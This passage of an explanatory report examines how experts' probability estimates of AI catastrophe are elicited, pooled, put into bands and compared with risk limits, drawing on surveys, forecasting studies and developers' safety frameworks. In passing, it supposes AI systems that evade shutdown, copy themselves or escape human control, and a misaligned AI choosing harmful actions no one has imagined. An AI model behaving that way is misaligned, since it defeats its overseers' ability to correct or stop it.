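The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the project is better evidence of why such people differ than of how common such differences are.

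### Newer panels

Much of the apparent disagreement between surveys comes from differences in their questions. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and their panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing one by September 2030. They note that forecasting tournaments had produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Both sets of figures could be reasonable because they describe different events.

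Their survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts came from 37 countries. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each estimate came from between 34 and 163 people. They filled in the five-level severity scale twice, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. With pragmatic safeguards, the average chance of catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 17% to 7% for competition between developers, and it stayed at 5% or higher for every risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different safeguards, which would add another disagreement that the averages don't show.

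*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The two groups roughly agreed about a relatively small disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

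Estimates can vary much less within a narrowly recruited panel, because people who think the risk is 1 in a million seldom choose to work on it. In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, little more than one order of magnitude.

### Five experts and three pooled answers

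Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an AI system escapes human control and causes a global catastrophe in the next ten years. Their answers are 0.000001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.3. An analyst sorts these into tenfold bands, placing any value that falls on a boundary in the higher band.

| Pooling rule | Result | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the five and divide by 5 | 0.062, or 1 in 16 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
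| Median: take the middle answer | 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the five and take the fifth root | 0.00079, or 1 in 1,270 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

The same pattern appears in the tournament's real data. When the 156 non-zero estimates for AI extinction by 2100 are converted to yearly risks, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 830, the median is 1 in 7,800 and the geometric mean is 1 in 18,000, which fall in three different bands.

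**The arithmetic mean.** If the analyst has no reason to trust one expert more than another, she can give each of the five answers an equal chance of being right and average them, just as a single assessor averages the rates she considers possible. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the individual scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the catastrophe happens, the mean of 0.062 scores 0.879, and the five experts score 0.894 on average. If it doesn't, the mean scores 0.004, and the experts average 0.018.

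The drawback of the mean is that one expert's estimate of 0.3 makes up 96% of the total. Without it, the mean would fall from 0.062 to 0.0028. The expert with the lowest estimate could change her answer from 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion without visibly affecting the mean.

**The median.** One extreme answer, high or low, can't move the median far. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) compared the median with the mean across 15,455 contests between professional economic forecasters. The median always beat the majority of participants, while the mean did so in only 67% of contests. Both had an average error of about 20%. Beating the majority means less for a single yes-or-no event, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and the median just does better than everyone on the wrong side of it. The median also ignores how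 far away the other answers are. If the top two experts both said 0.9, the median would still be 0.001.

The **geometric mean** averages the experts' positions on a logarithmic scale, so it suits tenfold bands. Most statisticians apply it to odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If it is applied to the chances themselves, the results don't sum to 1. The geometric mean of the five experts' chances of a catastrophe is 0.0008 and that of their chances of no catastrophe is 0.929, which leaves 7% unaccounted for. Using odds gives 0.00085, which is in the same band.

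*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the odds version of the geometric mean as an average of the experts' log-odds. This method gives more weight to an expert with strong grounds for ruling an event out. In that work's three-outcome example, one expert gives an outcome 36% and another gives it 5%. The arithmetic mean is 20.5%, while the geometric rule gives 15%. The same property makes the rule sensitive to one very low estimate when events are rare. If the lowest of the five experts changed her answer from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, the pooled result would fall tenfold. Under the convention in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), an answer of zero from her would make the pooled result zero. The geometric mean can also score worse than the experts do on average, which the arithmetic mean is guaranteed not to do. If the catastrophe happened, the geometric mean would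 score 0.998, compared with the experts' average of 0.894, where lower is better.

Tests on questions with known answers don't settle the choice of pooling rule. *ForecastBench* (2024) pooled forecasts from three AI models and found Brier scores of 0.197 for the median and 0.194 for the geometric mean, a difference well within the margin of error. The pooling rule matters less for everyday events, because forecasts of them seldom differ as widely as these five, which span a factor of 300,000.

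An analyst can also weight the experts by how much she trusts them, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes. To bring the arithmetic mean below 1 in 100, she would have to cut the highest expert's weight from 20% to about 2.4%. She would need the experts' track records to justify that, but near-term accuracy in the tournament had no meaningful relationship with their long-term risk forecasts.

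All these rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that such averages waste information when forecasters disagree. Suppose two experts both start from a risk of 1 in 1,000. One finds a warning sign that multiplies the odds by 10, so she says 1%. The other finds an unrelated sign that multiplies them by 30, so he says 2.9%. Someone who knew about both signs would multiply the odds by 300 and say 23%, but any average would be between 1% and 2.9%. The experts therefore need to share their evidence before anyone pools their estimates.

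As with a single assessor's estimate, the mean is suitable for calculating expected losses, provided that the analyst says how much of it comes from the highest answer. The median better describes what a typical panel member thinks. When the rules lead to different bands, as they do here, the analyst should also publish the individual estimates.

### What a single band leaves out

The arithmetic mean of the five experts' estimates falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A panel in which everyone said 6% would get the same rating, as would one with three experts at 0.1% and two at 15%. The published band doesn't show which kind of panel produced it. A regulator who saw the individual estimates might reasonably act on the number if everyone agreed, ask a split panel what divides it, and ask the lone expert at 30% what she knows that the others don't.

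Large surveys have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues report an average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with a 95% interval 9.5 percentage points wide. For a panel of 120, the number of experts who said they had expertise in that area, the interval implies a standard deviation between individual answers of roughly 27 percentage points. Nobody can answer below zero, so a spread larger than the average suggests that a minority gave much higher figures than the rest. If 28% of the panel had said 64% and everyone else had said 5%, the average and its interval would be about the same. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, leads with the number of risks whose average reaches 10%. Readers have to look at the charts to see how the probabilities were distributed.

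Experts can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. Suppose two people both put a risk at 1 in 1,000. One thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that AI systems will learn to evade shutdown and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if they do. The other reverses the two figures. If a test then shows that a system can evade shutdown, the first person's estimate rises to 1 in 100 and the second's to 1 in 10, so they are no longer in the same band.

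In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The totals are close, but the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. If the concerned group is right about the timing, safeguards are needed now, but if the sceptics are right, there is more time to develop them.

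### Disagreement is different from uncertainty

A wide range can mean that each expert is unsure, or that each is fairly sure of a different number. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated the two for forecasts of AI progress and its effects. They asked 339 experts for a range as well as a best guess, then divided the total variation into two parts:

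total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' forecasts

Across questions that allowed for ranges, 49% of the variation was uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% was disagreement between people. Experts disagreed starkly on some questions. For example, a quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

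The same formula works for the five experts if the analyst measures everything in orders of magnitude. Their estimates have a standard deviation of 1.85 orders. If each expert's own 90% range is two orders wide, its standard deviation is 0.61. The total variance is then 0.37 + 3.42 = 3.79, and disagreement accounts for 90% of it. Data that narrowed each expert's own range would therefore barely reduce the total variance. Uncertainty and disagreement would contribute equally only if each expert's range were about six orders wide.

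Publishing only the combined range of 1 in a million to 3 in 10 makes it look as if no expert has a firm view. If the experts are that unsure, they need better evidence. If they are confident but disagree, someone should find out whether they have seen different evidence, imagined different events or drawn different conclusions from the same facts.

### Whether more rounds settle the matter

Delphi rounds can resolve apparent disagreements that arise because experts read a definition differently. They can also introduce experts to arguments they had missed. One participant in Saeri and colleagues' study reported changing scores after reading other experts' comments about how competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. Another, who was rating environmental harm, kept their judgement from the previous round.

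The experts still disagreed on deeper questions. Most of that panel expected AI to cause "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements rather than resolving them. They set a formal test of consensus for ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. For severity, they set no such test and published averages and distributions. The tournament's teams also converged very little, although members had a financial reason to persuade each other.

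The range of estimates can narrow over several rounds even if nobody has learned anything. Some experts may move towards the group to avoid standing out, although anonymity reduces that pressure. Others may drop out. If the expert who said 0.3 left the five-person panel, the arithmetic mean would fall by a whole band without anyone changing their mind. A survey's design can also discourage people from changing their answers. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's previous answers to save time, so keeping an estimate took less effort than changing it.

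Organisers can check for these effects by publishing the first-round and last-round estimates side by side, only for people who completed both rounds, and by asking everyone who changed their estimate to give a reason. A change made because of a new fact deserves more weight than one made because the group's average was different.

Time may narrow disagreements more than debate does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two forecasts that the same people made nine months apart, rating how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages fell from 0.36 points to 0.17 as both groups raised their forecasts. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The question was about AI's overall impact, and people may be slower to change their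 minds about extinction, because events provide less evidence about it.

### Three ways to show disagreement

The simplest remedy is to count the experts in each band. For the five experts, the counts are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, from the lowest band chosen (1 in a million to 1 in 100,000) to the highest (1 in 10 to certainty). These counts show that there is no consensus and that no pooled figure represents the group. With so few experts, the analyst could also just print all five estimates. Counts are more useful with a hundred experts, when they show whether the answers form one cluster or two. But they don't show whether two people in the same band have opposite reasons.

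Separate bands for each camp are easier to read, and they worked for the adversarial collaboration because the organisers had recruited two camps from the start. The five experts don't split clearly into camps. The geometric mean of the lowest three estimates is about 1 in 22,000, but including the fourth raises it to about 1 in 5,600, which is in the next band up. The analyst could therefore choose the grouping that suits her argument. To prevent this, she should define camps by something other than the estimates, such as profession or an answer to a separate question, and report how many people are in each.

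The most informative remedy is to find the premise the experts disagree about. Suppose all five agree that the chance of catastrophe is about 40% if an AI system can evade shutdown for a month, and at most 1 in a million if none can. Then they disagree only about whether a system can evade shutdown that long. The expert with the highest estimate must give this premise a probability of about 75%, the middle one about 1 in 400, and the lowest no more than about 1 in 400,000. The analyst can publish two bands that all five accept, one for each case, and list the experts' probabilities for the premise separately, which also shows readers what to test next.

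Separate risk bands for slow and rapid AI progress might leave most of the disagreement among experts inside each band. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do, and less because they differ on how soon it will arrive. The adversarial collaboration found much the same for existential risk, since both sides expected powerful AI by 2100. The institute's panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, which are still useful to a reader who has a view about the pace.

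Some disputes may have no single premise that divides people so clearly. Twenty-two participants spent eight weeks looking for questions that would narrow their disagreement, and one of their best near-term questions would close only a twentieth of the gap. If the five experts still disagreed about the chance of catastrophe once the premise was settled, the analyst would have to publish the number of experts in each band for each way the premise could turn out. That takes more space than one band, but a regulator could see which part of the disagreement a test might resolve and which would remain.

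## How much information a band throws away

An assessor who reports "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" instead of "1 in 3,000" discards whatever she knew about where in the band the probability lies, unless she knew only the band itself. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much information forecasters of world politics lose this way in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*.

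### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The study covers 1,832 volunteers who each made at least 25 predictions in a year. They gave numeric probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project randomly assigned some of them to teams and some to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year it named the top 2% as superforecasters.

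Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories and replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three equal categories, for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. They then calculated how much this raised the Brier score (the squared error) on each question. The table gives the mean increase in error across questions, with the median in brackets.

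| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, with the US intelligence directive's ranges | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| 7 equal ranges | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| 3 equal ranges | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236% (54.7%) |
| 2 equal ranges | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562% (142%) |

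The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors before rounding were tiny. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, her squared error is 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, raises the error 51-fold, but only to 0.005.

The top two rows have the same number of categories, yet the superforecasters' mean loss is 40% in one and 6% in the other. The directive's ranges are narrower at the ends of the scale, where good forecasters make their most confident predictions. So where the boundaries fall can matter as much as the number of bands. This favours scales that separate small probabilities. A tenfold scale would still do badly on many of these questions, because its top band runs from 10% to certainty.

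Less skilled forecasters sometimes gained from rounding. Rounding forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range improved the typical Brier score across all forecasters by 0.5%. The typical logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, improved by 7.5%. Overconfidence is a likely reason, since 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%. For superforecasters, the same rounding made the typical Brier score 32% worse.

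Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories that caused no detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11. Forecasters who had training or worked in a team could use finer scales than others, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. So an organisation could probably teach its assessors to use narrower bands, at least for questions like these.

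Most of the AI risks that assessors put in bands are unlike the questions in this study. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and judges could then record a clear answer. The analysis used no scale finer than whole percentages, so it can't show whether anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The study is good evidence against using three categories for next quarter's cyberattacks, but it provides little evidence about how finely anyone can estimate the chance of losing control of AI by 2100.

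### Why accuracy scores barely register small probabilities

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.001 and an assessor reports 0.003. On average, this mistake worsens her Brier score by (0.003 − 0.001)² = 0.000004. Her average loss on the logarithmic score is:

0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.003) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 ÷ 0.997) ≈ 0.0009

An assessor who says 0.3% when the truth is 0.1% loses as much on the Brier score as a forecaster who says 50.2% when the truth is 50%, and as much on the logarithmic score as one who says 52.1%. Few people would worry about either of the forecaster's errors. But if the event would cost $10 billion, the assessor's error raises the estimated expected loss from $10 million to $30 million, and someone may spend up to $20 million too much to prevent the event.

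Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to show how hard such errors can be to detect. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a probability below 1%, so she may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

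Those totals are so high because luck on the everyday questions affects the scores much more than the difference between the forecasters does. If both forecasters answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. If every event had a true probability of 0.001, about 3,000 forecasts would usually be enough to show that a forecaster who always said 0.003 was wrong. Nobody can run such a test on catastrophes, but a developer could run one on its models' small, frequent failures.

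### The cost depends on the decision

The effect of using a band instead of an exact number is easier to see in money than in accuracy scores. In the earlier power grid example, the expected loss was between $1 million and $10 million a year. Wherever the risk lies in that band, a safeguard that prevents the shutdown is worth buying at $500,000 a year but not at $20 million. A more exact number would not change either decision.

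At a price of $3 million a year, the right decision depends on where the expected loss falls within the band. If the grid's owner treats every position on the logarithmic scale as equally likely, the average expected loss is $3.9 million, so he should buy. But there is a 48% chance that the exact figure is below $3 million, in which case he should not. Averaged over all cases, not knowing the exact figure costs him about $560,000 a year. He should pay no more than that for a better estimate, and only if the assessor can produce one.

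Friedman and colleagues point out that analysts often can't know in advance which decisions a small change in probability will affect, so they shouldn't discard information unnecessarily. An assessor can easily follow this advice by printing her central estimate beside the band.

### The argument against any number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using numbers for existential risk in public policy at all. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. In their view, a probability can't provide that justification unless the forecaster shows where it came from. They consider three possible sources and reject each.

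Past cases are one source of risk estimates. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about.

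This objection doesn't apply to a band if the plausible comparisons agree to within the band's width. A 20% disagreement fits inside a tenfold band, and ransomware attacks leave enough records to make a band reasonable. If one comparison suggests 1 in a million and another suggests 1 in 20, a tenfold band would be as arbitrary as a single number, because a band that covers both has to span nearly five orders of magnitude.

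Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk has no comparable theory, because the unknowns concern technological progress and how people govern it. A band mostly has the same problem, since each of its edges is also a probability that needs a reason.

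Setting an upper limit requires less theory than setting a full band. Suppose one route to catastrophe requires someone to steal a model, and the evidence shows that the chance of theft is at most 1 in 50 a year. The risk from that route is then at most 1 in 50 a year, whatever would happen after the theft.

Without data or theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success in predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction, that scoring forecasts doesn't reveal inflated estimates of rare events, and that the forecasts take too long to check. They also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to study it or forecast its risks. In their view, the estimates, which differ by orders of magnitude between forecasters, mostly reflect what the forecasters already believed.

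Bands have all of these problems too. If an estimate is a hundred times too high, a tenfold band around it is still in the wrong place. But a band with a stated rule does solve one smaller problem, that readers may mistake a forecaster's mean for her median.

The argument is narrower than its title may suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to existential risk forecasts as academic work, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies. They also see a role in policy for forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects. Their objections are therefore much weaker against a band for next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud than against one for human extinction.

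### Ignorance and events no one has imagined

A probability also doesn't show how much its author knows, which is why intelligence analysts state their confidence separately. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that the omission is harmless, because anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3, the share of stars among the visible sides. Only one side is known to have a star, so the chance is at least one in six, which he calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so the chance could be as high as four in six, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

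By his method, an expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction could have strong evidence on both sides, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. She could also have almost no evidence, with Belief at 0.1% and Plausibility at 99.7%. In the second case, a tenfold band around 25% would hide what a policymaker most needs to know, which is that the estimate rests on almost no evidence.

The method has its own difficulties. Lohn combines the judgements of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their joint Belief is 32% if each expert assigns the remainder to ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if each assigns it to no catastrophe happening. He acknowledges that different ways of combining evidence can give strange and varied results. His two extra questions are useful even without the arithmetic: how strong is the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong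 is the evidence that it won't?

*Dark Speculation* raises a problem that those questions can't solve. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that no one has. The total risk is the sum of all three, but an estimate can cover only the first two. Unimagined catastrophes can only add to the total, so if the assessor is right about the scenarios she listed, her lower edge still holds for the total risk, but her upper edge may not. She should therefore write "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 from the scenarios listed" and not present the upper edge as a limit on all risk from the system.

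As a remedy, the paper proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. Keeping the groups separate lets the underwriters assign a very low probability even to a vivid scenario.

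Suppose the writers produce 20 scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year and a loss of $50 billion. Together they add $100 million a year to the expected loss. In the paper's model, an analyst who would have noticed only 30% of this risk without the exercise underestimates the expected loss by $70 million a year. The underwriters' estimates can still be wrong, because there is no real event to check them against, and the writers will still fail to imagine some catastrophes. The paper also warns that malicious people could learn from the scenarios, and that a misaligned AI system might choose the harmful actions that humans haven't thought of.

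### The case for a rough number anyway

Decisions still depend on probability when people refuse to give a number. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to make it worthwhile. A government that cares only about money and rejects a $5 million safeguard that would certainly prevent a $10 billion loss is acting as if the risk of that loss were below 1 in 2,000, and stating that figure would let others dispute it.

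Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Where such policies exist, this approach is sensible and requires no estimate of extinction risk. But it can't settle whether to adopt a costly measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is high. Anyone who says a policy suits a range of estimates also has to say where the range ends.

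A critic can argue that either end of a stated range is wrong, or ask which comparison or assumption produced the range. When a forecast is vague, people first have to agree on what the forecaster meant. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) had several readers assign probabilities to 237 predicted events in 14 political documents, and had other people judge whether the events had happened. The readers' answers were fairly well correlated, but one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%.

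Even a rough calculation can rule out extreme claims. Suppose someone says that each release of a new AI model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe within a month, and 100 releases have passed without one. If the claim were true and the releases were independent, the chance of this record would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. That is enough to reject the claim for those releases. The record is only weak evidence against a claim of 1 in 1,000 per release, and the next model may be more dangerous than the previous hundred.

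### Do wide bands protect the assessor?

Some critics complain, conversely, that a band commits the assessor to too little. The essay *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock as saying he can "confidently forecast" that aliens may attack tomorrow and never be wrong. A band from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 is nearly as hard to prove wrong. In the earlier cyber example, the assessor gives a 54% chance that the true rate lies in a tenfold band centred on her median. Without learning anything new, she can raise that to 97% by widening the band to a factor of 1,000.

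*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) argues that foreign policy officials often avoid assessing uncertainty and make worse decisions as a result. According to the CIA's review of the book, Friedman wants analysts to say "75 percent" and not just "70 to 85 percent". The review says he also found that, after intelligence failures, critics blame analysts for not engaging seriously with uncertainty as often as for being specific, which suggests that being vague does little to protect analysts from blame.

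Friedman and Zeckhauser go further in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, arguing that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into one clearer estimate. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 30% or 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and Obama found the discussion confusing. A single average is enough for an immediate decision based on expected costs and benefits. But a range still helps someone decide whether to wait for more evidence, and only the assessor can say how her belief is spread across it.

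Organisations can discourage needlessly wide ranges by using the interval score, a standard rule that penalises width. For a 90% range on a logarithmic scale, the penalty is the width in orders of magnitude, plus 20 points for each order by which the true value falls outside the range. The cyber assessor's honest range of 2.2 orders has an expected penalty of 2.8. Stretching it to five orders would raise the expected penalty to about 5.0, and claiming 90% confidence in a tenfold range would raise it to about 4.7. Scoring a range requires knowing the true value, so the rule suits forecasts of next year's ransomware losses better than forecasts of extinction.

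### When to use something else

Narrower bands suit events that assessors can count, such as attacks that get past a model's safeguards in tests. If the probability is roughly between 10% and 90%, a percentage or a band about ten percentage points wide is better than a tenfold band. More detail is also worth seeking when a decision depends on where the probability falls within the current band, provided that new evidence could realistically narrow the estimate.

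A distribution is better when someone will multiply the result by a loss or combine it with other risks, especially if the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. He prefers to show the whole distribution, though, because he considers means misleading when uncertainty is this wide. An assessor who publishes a distribution should say what supports its shape, because Lohn warns that analysts can rarely justify the standard curves they assume.

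An assessor should give no number if her honest range would cover most of the scale, or if she can't give a reason for either edge. She can instead list the evidence for and against the event, and calculate how likely the event would have to be for each policy to be worthwhile. She should not write "low" instead of a number, because "low" is also an estimate.

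## Comparing a band with a risk limit and testing the claim

A band can settle a decision only if someone has already said how much risk is too much. Aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, there are rules about how developers should set limits, and some example figures, but no agreed number.

### Risk tiers and numeric limits

A risk tier is a level of risk that an organisation has linked in advance to safeguards or decisions. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a developer defines tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must also justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the total risk, acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold,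 restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

The Code doesn't specify an acceptable probability of harm. A developer must take its probability estimate into account, but it can define its tiers by capability alone, so it never has to compare a band with a numeric limit.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, would base tiers on expected harm. In one example from their memo, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Both figures fall in the tenfold band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so their scheme would need narrower bands. Another example in the memo is a hypothetical safeguard that costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model. If the safeguard cut the risk by 10%, the risk would move to a lower tenfold band only about 1 time in 20.

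A limit can also be a plain number. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. They recommend stating such increases in absolute terms, which would make this one 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest a limit of the form "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In another example, which they call fictional, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. (The printed sentence refers to damage "below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".)

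Other industries offer no obvious risk limit to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Some regulators tighten the limit faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to a million deaths, this formula gives a limit of 1 in a quadrillion a year, and no evidence could show that an AI system meets it.

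A limit also has to match the range of risks it covers. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the same total. Similarly, a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for fifty AI risks together allows an average of 1 in 50,000 a year for each. Limits on the increase in risk from one model to the next have a similar problem because the increases add up. If each release may add 1 in 1,000 to the annual risk, twenty releases can add 1 in 50. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such shifting baselines can let the overall risk grow unnoticed.

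Koessler and colleagues would let numeric limits inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. For now, they would mainly use the limits to choose which capabilities should trigger safeguards. This is sensible, but it weakens one of their arguments for having limits, which is that a company with a model ready for release has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable. Such a company can find reasons to exceed a limit that is only one consideration among several.

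### What developers have committed to

Developers have mostly not stated such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of 12 developers expressed its risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity, and none described a process for setting one. Some gave only the severity. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, and OpenAI named thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through. Capability thresholds are much more common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in nine of 12 policies.

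Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a newer review that used evidence up to 3 June, suggests only partial progress. It judged that the fuller frameworks of five leading developers "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A numeric limit also does little unless the developer acts when a model exceeds it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

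### A band below the limit, and a band above it

In the earlier cyber example, the assessor's median was 0.0009 attacks a year, which put the risk in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in 500, the model seems to pass because the whole band is below the limit, even though the assessor's own figures imply a 30% chance that the true rate is above it. Her mean, 0.003, is also above the limit, and the model would fail if she had assigned the band by her 95th percentile instead of her median. A band below the limit is therefore reassuring only if the assessor also gives the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit.

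If the limit is instead 1 in 100,000, the whole band lies above it, and the assessor gives only about a 0.2% chance that the true rate is within the limit. To meet the limit, the developer needs safeguards that cut the risk at least tenfold if the true rate is at the bottom of the band and at least a hundredfold if it is at the top.

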